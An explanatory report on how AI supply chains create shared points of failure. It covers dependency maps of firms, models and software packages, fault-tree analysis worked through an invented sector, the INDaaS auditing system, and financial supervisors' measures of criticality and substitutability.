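Cen and colleagues conclude that these companies hold the groups together and that "the network is sensitive to the failure of these actors". This is plausible, but the counts give it limited support. When more than half of all links cross between groups, a company with many links will nearly always have many that cross, so ranking companies by cross-group links largely repeats the ranking by total links. Deleting each company in turn and counting the customers left without a supplier would test the conclusion more directly.

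### Maps of models and datasets

Large companies seldom fail all at once. A fault more often affects one model, dataset or piece of software, so some researchers use these as the nodes of the supply network instead of companies.

An early example is *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023), which listed, for each dataset, model and application, the others needed to build it. By March 2023 it covered 64 datasets, 128 models and 70 applications, with 356 dependencies among them. It showed that at least five organisations had trained models on The Pile, a text collection from the research group EleutherAI. Those models would have kept working if The Pile had gone offline, but an error in it could have affected all of them.

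The researchers compared this with car safety, where a regulator can trace a faulty brake to every car that contains it, or trace several faulty cars back to a shared part. They doubted that anyone could reliably do the same for a poisoned dataset. They found the dependency structure of commercial products "almost entirely unknown", and they used the term "dark matter" for assets that must exist but that the public knows almost nothing about, such as the data behind GPT-4.

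For open-weight models, much of the family history is public. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and built family trees from the tags that developers can add to name the model they adapted. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct children were adapted further, so most of the descendants came through those two.

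A family tree of models can show which ones might share an inherited fault, but not which ones do. Laufer and colleagues found that two models adapted from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. However, they compared the models' descriptions, such as licence and language, and did not test whether the models made the same mistakes. The tree is also missing links where developers left out the tag naming a model's parent.

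*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) connected such trees to working software by linking 12,180 projects on GitHub to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets. The links were meant to reveal licence conflicts, but they could also be used to list the projects that use a faulty model.

Family trees do not show how much people use each model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which cover 2.2 billion downloads. It counts each user at most once per model per day. Many of its results also exclude downloads of models more than a year old, because automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses.

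Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as independent developers and online communities published their own versions. Concentration began to rise again in 2025 on both the Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the Gini coefficient. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads in the most recent year.

Three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models, for example by compressing them to run on smaller machines, had more than 22% of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues regard it as valid to credit these downloads either to the repackager or to the developer of the original model. Crediting the developer is better for estimating how far a flaw in the original model could spread, while crediting the repackager is better for estimating the effect of tampering with the repackager's files. A single market-share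 table can show only one of these dependencies, but a graph can include the developer and the repackager as separate nodes.

Download counts are still a rough measure of dependence. A company may download a model once and use it to serve millions of people, and some downloaded models are never used.

### Shared software libraries

Most AI applications use packages, which are ready-made software that programmers install from public collections. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped 13,486 packages related to language models and 28,704 dependencies among them. Gateways were the largest category, with 3,165 packages.

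More than 99% of the packages had fewer than five direct dependents, but a few had many more. The package for sending requests to OpenAI's models had 1,891, the data-analysis package pandas had 1,864, and transformers, a package for running and training models, had 1,043. About 2,485 packages depended on the OpenAI package directly or indirectly.

The researchers also traced 180 known security flaws through the graph. On average, a flaw affected 8.3 packages one step away, 142.1 two steps away and 237.8 three steps away. The median flaw affected only 3, 5 and 31 packages at those distances, so a few flaws in widely used packages account for most of the averages.

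To find less obvious weak points, Hu and colleagues divided each package's betweenness by its degree. The package language-model-toolkit had only two links but one of the highest scores, because it connected otherwise separate parts of the graph. But if those links lead to packages that it uses, its failure would not harm them. Someone therefore has to check which way the dependencies run to tell whether a package with a high score is a weak point.

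Some flaws spread in ways that a map of declared dependencies cannot record. In 2024 the security company Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted data over a network connection without checking who had sent it, then unpacked the data with a Python tool that can run any program hidden inside, which could let an attacker take control of the machine. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that the company later found nearly the same code in Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM, vLLM, SGLang and a product from the company Modular. These are all inference servers, programs that run a model and return its answers.

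Developers had copied the vulnerable code from one project to another. The affected file in SGLang opened with a note that it was adapted from vLLM. Meta fixed its software in October 2024, and vLLM, Nvidia and Modular fixed theirs in May and June 2025. *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (The Hacker News, November 2025) also listed a Microsoft research project among those affected. Oligo Security said that this project remained vulnerable and that SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

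Oligo Security, which sells protection against such flaws, showed that attacks were possible but did not report that anyone had used this flaw to cause an outage. Still, the public fixes and the note in the SGLang file are strong evidence of a shared weakness. A map of declared dependencies might show that all these programs used the same networking library, ZeroMQ. But the flaw was in how they used it, and such a map does not link copied code to the project it came from.

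A dependency map can also overstate the reach of a fault. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that on 24 March 2026, attackers added code to two versions of LiteLLM, a gateway package with over 95 million downloads a month, to steal passwords and access keys. A map would show every application that used LiteLLM as a descendant. But LiteLLM's developers said customers who ran its official ready-made server image were unaffected because the image used fixed versions of its components, according to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*.

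The attackers apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing new releases (Openwall, 2026). LiteLLM does not need Trivy to run, so a map of the software a live service uses would not include Trivy.

### What the arrows leave out

Maps built from public documents are more likely to show relationships that stay in the news. About 80% of the monthly links in the network of Cen and colleagues came from a single document, so missing one article can remove a link. By contrast, Microsoft and OpenAI appear together in all 48 months.

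An arrow's direction can also be misleading, because a failure can spread in the opposite direction. Cen and colleagues draw an arrow from OpenAI to Google Cloud because OpenAI offers its models there. If Google Cloud failed, customers who reached OpenAI's models through it would lose access.

The arrows also don't show volume, so a pilot project counts as much as a multibillion-dollar order. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that "non-equal" dependencies look the same in their graph, and they added a page of details for each item to compensate. On those pages they distinguished information that must exist but is undisclosed from information they had looked for but not found. They also proposed that each major developer appoint someone to keep its entries up to date.

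Cen and colleagues likewise present their rankings as illustrations of how the data can be used. They hope to add more starting organisations, and they advise readers to check any critical link against its source. This suggests that a supervisor could use a map to decide which suppliers to ask about first, then ask their customers what would stop working if those suppliers failed.

Those answers matter because a graph does not show whether two suppliers are alternatives or are both required. Suppose firm 5, which uses provider B, also signs a contract with C. An analyst adds the same arrow from C to firm 5 whether the firm can use either provider or needs both, and C's degree rises from three to four. If firm 5 can use either provider, losing B now stops two firms instead of three, and losing C still stops two. If its application needs both, losing B still stops three firms, and losing C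 now stops three instead of two.

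## Finding the single points of failure in one service

Reliability engineers start from one service that must not stop, work backwards through everything that could stop it, and draw the result as a fault tree. The tree shows which suppliers must all work for the service to run and which can replace each other, a difference that the arrows of a dependency graph don't show.

Engineers at Bell Labs introduced fault trees in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile, according to *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey by Ruijters and Stoelinga. The American nuclear industry turned to this kind of analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002).

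### Drawing the tree

In the invented sector, firm 1 uses model provider A for a critical application. Suppose it now signs up provider B as a backup. Gateway G sends each request to A and switches to B if A does not respond. Both providers still run in data centre P.

The engineer first defines the top event, which is the failure that the fault tree will explain. Here it is "the application gets no answer from any model". A firm that also worries about wrong answers needs a wider definition and a larger tree. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) describes one such problem, "silent degradation", in which a model keeps answering on time while its answers get worse.

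The engineer then asks what could directly cause the top event, what could cause each of those causes, and so on. Logic gates join the causes to their effects. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough to produce the effect, while an AND gate means that all the causes must occur together.

- The application gets no answer (OR)
  - Gateway G fails
  - Neither model answers (AND)
    - A cannot answer (OR)
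      - A's own software fails
      - Data centre P fails
    - B cannot answer (OR)
      - B's own software fails
      - Data centre P fails

The entries with nothing below them are basic events. P appears twice but is a single event, because there is only one building. An engineer with more detail about P could divide it into events such as power and cooling failures. Some sites also have their own backups. AWS, for instance, separates its infrastructure into independent zones so that one fault is less likely to affect most of a service's machines. If a model could run in either of two zones, the tree would need another AND gate.

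### Deriving the minimal cut sets

A cut set is any group of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if every event in it is necessary. To find the minimal cut sets from the top down, the engineer replaces each gate with its inputs, writing + for OR and × for AND:

service down = G + (neither model answers)

service down = G + (A + P) × (B + P)

Multiplying out the brackets gives:

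service down = G + A×B + A×P + P×B + P×P

P×P is just P, because the same event counted twice is still one event. A×P and P×B can also go, because P is enough without A or B. This leaves:

service down = G + P + A×B

The minimal cut sets are therefore {G}, {P} and {A, B}, so G and P are single points of failure. A was also one until the firm added B.

Software does this for larger trees, some of which have more than a million minimal cut sets. Stamatelatos and colleagues explain that programs often leave out the least likely sets, such as those with a probability below one in a trillion.

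### Calculating the downtime

A component's unavailability is the fraction of time it is out of service. If engineers repair the component after each failure, its unavailability is roughly the failure rate multiplied by the average repair time. A gateway that fails four times a year for a little over two hours each time has an unavailability of about 0.1%.

| Component | Share of time down | Hours a year |
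|---|---|---|
| Gateway G | 0.1% | 8.8 |
| Data centre P | 0.2% | 17.5 |
| A's own software | 0.5% | 43.8 |
| B's own software | 0.5% | 43.8 |

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its events. Adding up the minimal cut sets gives the unavailability of the service:

0.001 + 0.002 + (0.005 × 0.005) = 0.003025

The service is down about 0.30% of the time, or 26.5 hours a year. The sum slightly overstates the exact figure, 0.003023, because it double-counts the times when two cut sets fail together. The error grows as failures become more common. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of ten independent cut sets with a probability of 0.1 each, where the sum is 1 but the true figure is 0.65.

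Suppose a planner forgets the gateway, G, and treats A and B as independent. Each provider, including its data centre, is down about 0.7% of the time, so the planner multiplies 0.7% by 0.7% and gets 0.005%, or 26 minutes a year. That is about one-sixtieth of the correct figure. Forgetting G leaves out nearly 9 hours a year, and counting the shared data centre as two separate ones leaves out another 17.5. The backup is still worth having, since the service would be down for about 70 hours a year without it.

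These are long-run averages. P's 17.5 hours a year could mean one outage of that length every year or a week-long outage every decade or so. A firm that could cope with the shorter outages might not survive the week-long one. Availability is the same in both cases, so engineers also calculate the mean time between failures.

### Deciding what to fix first

Importance measures rank the components by their effect on the top event. The Birnbaum measure is the difference that a component's failure makes to the probability of the top event:

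Birnbaum(i) = P(service down, given that i has failed) − P(service down, given that i works)

The Fussell-Vesely measure is the proportion of the downtime that involves the component:

Fussell-Vesely(i) = (sum of the probabilities of the minimal cut sets that contain i) / P(service down)

| Component | Birnbaum | Fussell-Vesely | Hours saved a year if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre P | 0.999 | 66% | 17.5 |
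| Gateway G | 0.998 | 33% | 8.7 |
| A's own software | 0.005 | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| B's own software | 0.005 | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The Birnbaum measure leaves out how often the component itself fails, so G and P score almost the same. The Fussell-Vesely measure includes how often it fails, so P scores twice as high as G because it is down twice as often. A's software is down five times as often as the gateway, but making that software perfect would prevent only 13 minutes of downtime a year. Firm 1 would waste its money if it paid A for a more reliable service and left G and P as they were.

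Deleting each node from the sector's dependency graph ranked the gateway (G) above the data centre (P), because G serves nine firms and P serves seven. Firm 1's fault tree ranks P above G. A supervisor could therefore reasonably start with the gateway, and firm 1 with the data centre.

An engineer who doesn't know the components' failure rates can still use a structural version of the Birnbaum measure. It counts the combinations of working and failed states among the other components in which the component under study determines whether the service works. With four components, the other three have eight possible combinations. G and P each determine the outcome in three of the eight, and A and B each in one.

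### Filling in the tree for an AI service

A fault tree will miss any point of failure that engineers haven't listed. For software, they can start with a software bill of materials, which NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) calls "an ingredients list for software". An AI bill of materials extends this to models and datasets. It sets out supply-chain information in a form that software can read, whereas a model card mainly describes how a model behaves and what it is for, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) proposes fields that include software libraries, hosting requirements and the sources of training data.

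In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published its first guidance on what such a list should contain, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*. It has seven groups of entries, including models, datasets and infrastructure, according to OffSeq's *G7 Countries Release AI SBOM Guidance*. The guidance is voluntary, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

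An ingredients list gives the engineer candidates for basic events, but not the gates that connect them. A live service also depends on accounts and permissions that are not ingredients of any model. The table lists some that firm 1 might have to add.

| Dependency | How it could fail | New minimal cut set |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Staff cannot sign in to the application | {identity service} |
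| Network name service | The application cannot find the gateway | {name service} |
| Key store | The gateway cannot read the access keys for A or B | {key store} |
| Shared billing account | A missed payment suspends both A and B | {billing account} |
| Quota with B | B accepts only part of the firm's usual traffic | {A, B's quota} |

A low quota on B can cause more downtime than B's outages. Suppose B's quota is too low during the firm's busiest hours, which make up 10% of the year. If A fails independently of how busy the firm is, the cut set {A, B's quota} has a probability of 0.005 × 0.1, or 0.05%. That adds more than four hours of downtime a year, twenty times the contribution of {A, B}. If A tends to fail when its customers are busiest, the true figure is higher.

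Firms may not know where they use AI. Shelby recommends listing every AI component that each important service relies on, but notes that these lists are often incomplete because vendors build AI into their products or delivery teams add it without updating the register. Unapproved use, which Thapa and colleagues call shadow AI, is even harder to find. If an employee relies on a public chatbot to check claims, an outage of the chatbot may slow the claims desk even though the firm never listed it.

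### Failure injection and failover drills

Engineers can check the map by breaking something on purpose, which is called failure injection. They can also rehearse the switch to a backup in a failover drill. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly selected failures reported by users of large distributed systems, and argued in *Simple testing can prevent most critical failures* that most of the worst were preventable.

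Firm 1 could begin by blocking all requests to A at the gateway. If B answers, A's failure alone does not stop the service. If B does not answer, the engineers may find that a key has expired or that the application cannot read B's replies. They should run the drill with a normal day's traffic, since a few test requests will not reach B's quota. They should also run it long enough to expose delayed failures. For example, an application that stores a login for an hour will keep working through a ten-minute test of the identity service's failure.

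A successful drill shows only that the service survived the fault that was tested. Suppose providers A and B both run in data centre P. If engineers block A at the gateway, B handles the requests and the drill succeeds, but a fire at P would stop both. To test for the loss of P, the engineers must already know that both providers run there and block them together.

Backups also break between drills. For a standby component that fails at rate λ and whose faults go unnoticed until the next test, the handbook by Stamatelatos and colleagues gives an average unavailability of:

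q = ½λT / (1 + ½λT)

T is the time between tests. Suppose something such as an expired key or a change to the model disables firm 1's connection to B about once a year. The backup is then out of order about a third of the time with annual tests and 4% of the time with monthly tests. Since A is down 0.5% of the time, A and the connection to B are both down for nearly 15 hours a year with annual tests and less than 2 hours with monthly tests.

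The same applies when the backup is a person. Shelby calls a fallback "fictional" if the firm has abandoned the manual process or no longer has staff who can do it. A firm whose backup is to process claims by hand should occasionally do so for a morning.

### Independence-as-a-Service

Drawing fault trees by hand is slow, and a firm cannot inspect its suppliers' equipment. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) proposes an automated alternative called INDaaS, which checks, before anything fails, whether supposedly independent backups share components. Zhai's thesis, *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (2015), gives a fuller account.

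One of the thesis's examples closely resembles data centre P. A storm in Dublin knocked out a local power source and its backup generator, and both Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region were unavailable for many hours.

INDaaS first collects dependencies with existing tools. One infers network connections from traffic, another lists each machine's hardware, and a third lists the software packages needed by the programs the user names. INDaaS then builds a fault graph, a fault tree whose branches can share events, and looks for risk groups, Zhai's term for cut sets.

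Finding every minimal risk group can take too long to be practical, so INDaaS also offers a faster method based on random sampling. In each round, it tosses a virtual coin for each basic event to decide whether it has occurred, then works upwards through the gates. If the service fails, the method records the events that occurred. In a simulated data centre with 4,176 devices, a million rounds found 92% of the minimal risk groups in 90 minutes, while the exact method took 1,046 minutes. However, sampling may miss some groups or include events that aren't necessary for the service to fail.

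INDaaS ranks the groups by size, with single points of failure first, or by probability of failure if failure rates are available. For the probability ranking, it divides the probability that each group fails by the probability that the whole service fails. For firm 1, {P} would rank first at 66%, followed by {G} at 33% and {A, B} at 0.8%.

Zhai tested the system in three small case studies, two of which concerned backups within one data centre or cloud. The first used a model of a real data centre's network, in which there were 190 ways to place two copies of a service in different racks. Only 27 avoided an unexpected shared component, so an operator who chose at random would have had a 14% chance of avoiding one.

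The second test used a laboratory cloud with four servers. The cloud's automatic placement software had put both copies of a storage service on the same server. INDaaS listed that server and a network switch as single points of failure and recommended a different pair of servers. This is good evidence that the method can find mistakes people overlook, but the cloud was tiny and its owners could inspect all of it.

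### Comparing two providers' lists in private

The third case study dealt with providers that do not want to reveal their equipment to a customer or to each other. INDaaS can tell them how many components they share without revealing which ones, using a technique called private set intersection cardinality. For two providers, it works as follows:

1. Each provider converts every item on its list into a fixed-length code, encrypts the codes with its own key, shuffles them and sends them to the other.
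2. The other provider encrypts the codes again with its own key, shuffles them and sends them back.
3. The providers compare the two doubly encrypted lists and count the matches.

This works because the order of encryption makes no difference. In a toy version, each provider raises a number to the power of its key and keeps the remainder after dividing by 23. With keys 3 and 7, the number 5 becomes 14 whichever key is applied first. A component on both lists therefore ends up with the same code, but the shuffling hides which component it is.

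The result is a Jaccard similarity, the number of components the two lists share divided by the number of distinct components across both. It is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. Zhai compared the software behind four storage systems as if each belonged to a different cloud provider. The least similar pair, MongoDB and CouchDB, scored 0.14, and the most similar, Riak and MongoDB, scored 0.51. The calculation is practical for large providers. When three providers had 100,000 components each, it took about 200 seconds of computing time per provider.

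But a low score can be misleading because the method counts every component equally. Suppose A and B each list 1,000 components and share only data centre P. Their similarity is 1/1,999, or about 0.0005, which suggests they are almost independent, yet a fire at P would stop both. A customer needs to know whether any single shared component could stop both providers, which the score does not show.

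A shared component also counts only if both lists give it the same name. The prototype had standard names for two kinds of component, internet routers and software packages. It identified packages by name and version, so two versions of the same package counted as different even if both contained the same flaw. Zhai also found no systematic way to collect information about power supplies, so the prototype would have missed the cause of the Dublin outage.

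Providers could leave items off their lists to appear more independent. Zhai suggests that they sign and keep the data they submit, so that an authorised auditor can check it later. In return for taking part, they would gain a better reputation and a place on a list of audited providers. This seems a weak incentive for a market leader that customers will choose anyway.

INDaaS was a research prototype for cloud services in general. For AI services, providers would also need common names for data centres, model versions and gateways. The infrastructure entries in the G7 guidance could be a starting point, but providers would find overlaps only if they agreed to compare their bills of materials.

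### Where fault trees go wrong

A fault tree can be out of date soon after an engineer finishes it. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) notes that checks before launch, including those by INDaaS, miss risks that later network and software updates introduce. It presents CloudCanary, a system that repeats the analysis at each important change. This helps an operator that controls its own updates, but a firm that rents a model may not hear about a change, since the provider can replace the model version or move it to another building without notice. A fault tree drawn for Claude in April 2026 would have omitted the Colossus 1 data center, which Anthropic agreed to rent the following month.

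Failure rates are often little better than guesses, even for carefully studied machines. The NASA handbook's sample data for the Space Shuttle includes a burst disk (a safety seal) with no recorded failures. Its estimated failure rate has an error factor of 15, which usually means that the plausible range runs from one-fifteenth of the median to 15 times it. If the estimate for data centre P were equally uncertain, firm 1's expected downtime could be anywhere from about 10 to 270 hours a year.

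The list of single points of failure does not depend on these numbers, and the ranking often stays the same even when they are badly wrong. For {A, B} to matter as much as the gateway, A's and B's software would each have to be down more than 3% of the time, six times the assumed figure. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the probability of failure, and that events often differed in importance by orders of magnitude. Firm 1 can therefore be confident that G and P matter more than either provider's software, but not that P matters more than G.

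Early in the Apollo programme, an uncertain calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of bringing astronauts safely back from the Moon. The result discouraged NASA from further quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986, when the agency recognised the value of these methods for finding weaknesses in a design.

Missing causes are a more serious problem than inaccurate rates because, as Ruijters and Stoelinga note, software cannot find common causes from a fault tree alone. These causes depend on factors outside the tree, so experts have to look at each cut set and ask what could make all its events happen together. For {A, B}, the answer might be a flaw in code that both providers copied from the same project, as happened with several programs for running models.

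Once someone has thought of such a cause, the engineer can easily add it to the tree by putting it under both "A cannot answer" and "B cannot answer", where it becomes a new single point of failure. If it stopped both providers just 0.05% of the time, it would add more than four hours of downtime a year. In the original tree, A's and B's software failing together accounts for only 13 minutes a year, and that figure depends entirely on the assumption that they fail independently. Testing this assumption requires records of when the two providers failed.

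## Measuring by how critical a service is and how hard it is to replace

A supervisor who oversees hundreds of banks cannot draw a fault tree for every application each bank runs, so financial authorities ask simpler questions about each outside service. They assess its criticality, meaning how badly losing it would disrupt the bank's essential operations, and its substitutability, meaning how quickly and at what cost the bank could move to another supplier. They also ask how many other institutions use the same supplier, and whether any are large enough for their problems to spread.

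On this view, concentration is dangerous only when a service is both critical and hard to replace. A company that supplied every bank's meeting transcripts would have a monopoly, but during an outage people would take their own notes. Suppose instead that five large banks checked payments for fraud with the same specialist model, and none could manage without it for more than an hour. An outage at its supplier could hold up much of a country's payments, even if the supplier had a tiny share of the AI market.

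Financial authorities have done the most to turn this reasoning into things that can be counted. The Financial Stability Board's *Final report on enhancing third-party risk management and oversight* (2023) contains a toolkit that banks and supervisors can adapt to their own laws and circumstances. The Board applied the toolkit to AI services in its 2025 report on monitoring AI. It calls a service critical if losing it could significantly damage an institution's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet important legal duties. According to the 2025 report, criticality, market concentration and difficulty of replacement do not necessarily threaten the financial system on their own, but in combination they can when a service fails.

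### The ten firms, counting what matters

Suppose a supervisor of the invented sector counts only the five critical applications. Firm 1's runs on model provider A, those of firms 5, 6 and 7 run on B, and firm 8's runs on C. B now overtakes A, with 60% of the market to 20% each for A and C. The HHI for model providers rises from 0.30 to 0.44, and the effective number of suppliers falls from 3.3 to 2.3. Data centre P carries 80% of the critical applications, and gateway G carries all of them.

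These shares give the same weight to an application that a firm could move in an hour as to one that would take months. To account for how hard an application is to replace, the supervisor needs to know how long each firm can do without it and how long switching would take. British rules already require financial firms to decide how much disruption each important service can bear, a limit called an impact tolerance.

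Suppose the tolerance is eight hours for all five critical applications. Firms 1, 5 and 6 have tested their applications with both A and B and could switch between them in two hours. Firms 7 and 8 would need three weeks to adapt theirs to another model. All five firms could bypass the gateway and connect directly to their provider within an hour. The last column of the table shows how many critical applications would still be down eight hours into a day-long failure of each component.

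| Component that fails | Firms that stop | Critical applications that stop | Still down after 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway G | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Data centre P | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Provider A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Provider B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Provider C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Data centre Q | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The gateway falls from the top of the list to the bottom because firms can work around it. P remains a serious problem because firms 1, 5 and 6 can only switch between two providers in the same building. Firm 5 could replace B within two hours after a fault in B's software, but not after a fire at P. If the supervisor's questionnaire had a single box for substitutability, it would record only one of these cases.

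The size of the firms can change the order again. So far all ten have been equal in size, but suppose firm 8 held 55% of the sector's assets and each of the others held 5%. Firms with critical applications on C would then hold 55% of the assets, compared with 15% for B and 5% for A. C would become the supervisor's main concern among the model providers, even though it has only two customers.

### What supervisors could count

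The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators in five areas. Financial firms hold most of the data, although some of it is public.

| Area | Examples of what to count | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party relationships | Share of AI applications that outside companies supply, that use pre-trained models, or that run off the firm's premises | Financial firms, in their supplier registers and survey answers |
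| Criticality | Critical AI applications from outside suppliers; AI services named in recovery plans and maps of critical operations | Financial firms |
| Concentration | AI services, and critical ones, that rely on a single supplier or closely connected suppliers; exposure to particular countries | Each firm holds its own part, and an authority has to combine them |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of the main AI services; time and cost of switching; number of competitors | Public rankings and price lists for the services; financial firms for switching |
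| Systemic importance | Systemically important institutions that use outside AI for critical operations; share of the sector's assets held by all institutions that do so | Financial firms, together with the authorities' own financial data |

The share of applications that come from third parties is hard to measure consistently. Some banks report a model they bought and then modified as a third-party model, while others report it as their own, so two banks with identical systems could report different shares. Banks also buy ordinary business software that contains AI, which the Board proposes to count separately as indirect exposure. A bank can report this exposure only if its software suppliers tell it which products use AI.

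Criticality can change while the AI service stays the same. Shelby gives the example of a firm that answers customers' questions with an AI assistant and keeps enough call-centre staff to take over if the assistant fails. If the firm later cuts those staff to save money, the assistant becomes much harder to do without, but no new contract or software installation prompts a review. The Board recommends reassessing criticality periodically because it also depends on a firm's business model and how heavily the firm uses the service.

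Counting the critical services that rely on "closely connected" suppliers could identify P, but only after someone discovers that A and B share a building. Dependence on chip makers is even harder to trace. A few institutions buy chips directly, but the Board notes that many more depend on chip makers indirectly, through the cloud services they use.

To measure substitutability, a supervisor can start with public rankings of models. On 1 July 2025, six of the top 25 models on the LMArena leaderboard had open-source licences, but they came from only four developers. A supervisor worried about one model failing might count six alternatives, while one worried about a developer going out of business would count four. Neither count shows whether a bank's own application would work with any of these models, which depends on the bank's instructions to the model, its test results, its security approvals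 and any special features of its current supplier.

Another weakness of switching-time estimates is that each firm assumes it would be switching alone. If P burned down and all seven of its firms moved to C, C would have to serve nine firms instead of two. A firm's estimate could therefore be accurate for an ordinary day but wrong when all seven firms switch at once.

The indicators of systemic importance measure how far large institutions depend on outside AI, but not whether they depend on the same supplier. The count would be ten whether ten large banks used ten different suppliers or all used one. Breaking the figure down by supplier would fix this, as it did for firm 8 and provider C. Assets are also an imperfect guide to importance. A small company that processes card payments for thousands of shops may hold few assets, yet its failure could disrupt more people than the failure of a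 large fund manager.

### Sorting one firm's services into tiers

A bank can apply the same reasoning to its own suppliers. Shelby argues that many firms miss this step because they focus mainly on whether AI is trustworthy. They check that a model is accurate, fair and well documented, but a model that passes these checks can still leave the firm with no fallback when it stops working. Often a model-risk team approves the model while a separate operational-resilience team plans for outages, and the two rarely share a register.

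Shelby's remedy is a matrix that sorts each AI service by its criticality and by what the firm could do if it lost the service. A service is "substitutable" if the firm could switch to another model or provider with acceptable effort. It is "degradable" if the firm could fall back in time on something simpler, such as staff or fixed rules. It is "irreducible" if there is no workable fallback.

| Tier | Criticality | If the firm loses the service | What the firm should do |
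|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | It has no workable fallback | Inform the board, plan for the supplier's exit and work to make the service replaceable |
| 2 | High | It can switch or run a reduced service | Set limits for working without the AI and rehearse doing so |
| 3 | Low | It has no workable fallback | Watch for the service spreading into critical work |
| 4 | Low | It can switch easily | Monitor the service in the ordinary way |

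The call-centre example belongs in tier 2 while the staff remain. Shelby contrasts it with a bank that replaces its rule-based system for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model and then scraps the old system. The new model may be better at the job, but scrapping the old system moves the bank into tier 1. The bank could return to tier 2 by keeping the old rules up to date, at some cost.

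The "degradable" class is an improvement on asking only about other suppliers. The Financial Stability Board observes that building a leading generative model would cost most institutions so much, and require such scarce staff, that they often have to choose between using an outside company's model and using no generative AI. A bank that can tolerate going without generative AI for a week faces little risk from a week-long outage, however concentrated the market is.

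Shelby also wants impact tolerances to include correctness, so that they cover silent degradation. If a credit model begins to misjudge applicants after the bank enters a new market, those errors would never breach a tolerance of eight hours' downtime. The bank could instead run a fixed set of cases with known answers through the model every day and decide in advance how many errors count as a failure. This is harder with a rented model, because the bank cannot inspect it and the provider may change it without notice.

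*The AI Resilience Gap* makes its argument with three invented cases and has no data on how many of firms' services fall into each tier. Two people could place the same service differently because the boundaries between the classes depend on words such as "acceptable" and "viable". Shelby acknowledges this and suggests a numerical score for the time and effort needed to replace a service. The matrix covers one service at a time, so Shelby adds a separate check for providers that support many services, even if each service is in tier 4.

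### What authorities measure today

Most authorities are still at an early stage of monitoring AI. When the Financial Stability Board surveyed its members in 2025, they most commonly monitored AI by sending questionnaires to financial firms. Many authorities asked how many AI applications a firm used and how many came from outside suppliers, and several looked at which suppliers firms named most often.

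Only a few authorities asked how critical the applications were, and those that did mostly relied on the firms' own ratings. The Board found little evidence that authorities were studying substitutability in any depth. The supervisors' argument therefore rests on criticality and substitutability, which they seldom measure. Their surveys also generally left out the AI companies, which know most about the data centres and subcontractors that their customers share.

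The Board attributes this partly to the difficulty of judging criticality, which requires detailed knowledge of a firm's operations and of dependencies across the sector. Cost is another obstacle. Some authorities recommended shorter surveys with a few valuable questions, and one credited the simplicity of its voluntary survey for a very high response rate. A supervisor would probably learn more from asking each firm to name its three most critical AI services, and how long it could manage without each, than from a full inventory that half the firms decline to complete.

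### How many uses are critical in Britain

The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed firms on the materiality, or importance, of their AI systems. In 2024, firms rated 62% of their uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high, according to Tech Monitor. Highly material uses were most common in general insurance, retail banking, and risk and compliance. The Financial Stability Board reports that firms rated 12% of foundation model uses as highly material, and about 16% of third-party uses, which is about the same share as for AI uses overall.

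By 2026, highly material systems had fallen to around 7% of the total, although Wraight notes that their number had grown. Combining the 7% with third parties' shares of highly material systems (53%) and of all systems (39%) gives an estimate of how many third-party systems were highly material:

share of third-party systems rated highly material = (0.53 × 0.07) / 0.39 ≈ 10%

The same calculation for 2024 gives (0.35 × 0.16) / 0.33, or 17%, close to the 16% that the survey found directly. So the estimate for 2026 is probably about right, apart from rounding.

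The fall from 16% to 10% mostly reflects an increase in less important systems. The number of highly material systems rose, and so did third parties' share of them, so the number of highly material third-party systems in the survey must have risen by more than half. The number of respondents also rose by about two-thirds, so the average firm may not have had any more of these systems than before. For a supervisor worried about outages, the number of critical systems per firm would be much more useful than the percentage, which falls whenever a bank adds a less important system, such as an office assistant.

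Answers to the survey's more specific questions support the view that firms still keep AI away from their most sensitive work. Among firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy, according to DIGIT, and no more than 9% expected to use them within a year for any sensitive activity, such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. Saying whether an agent can initiate payments takes less judgement than rating its materiality, so these answers are probably easier to compare between firms.

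Wraight reports that 40% of responding firms considered critical third-party dependencies a high or severe concern in 2026, and 63% expected them to be one within three years.

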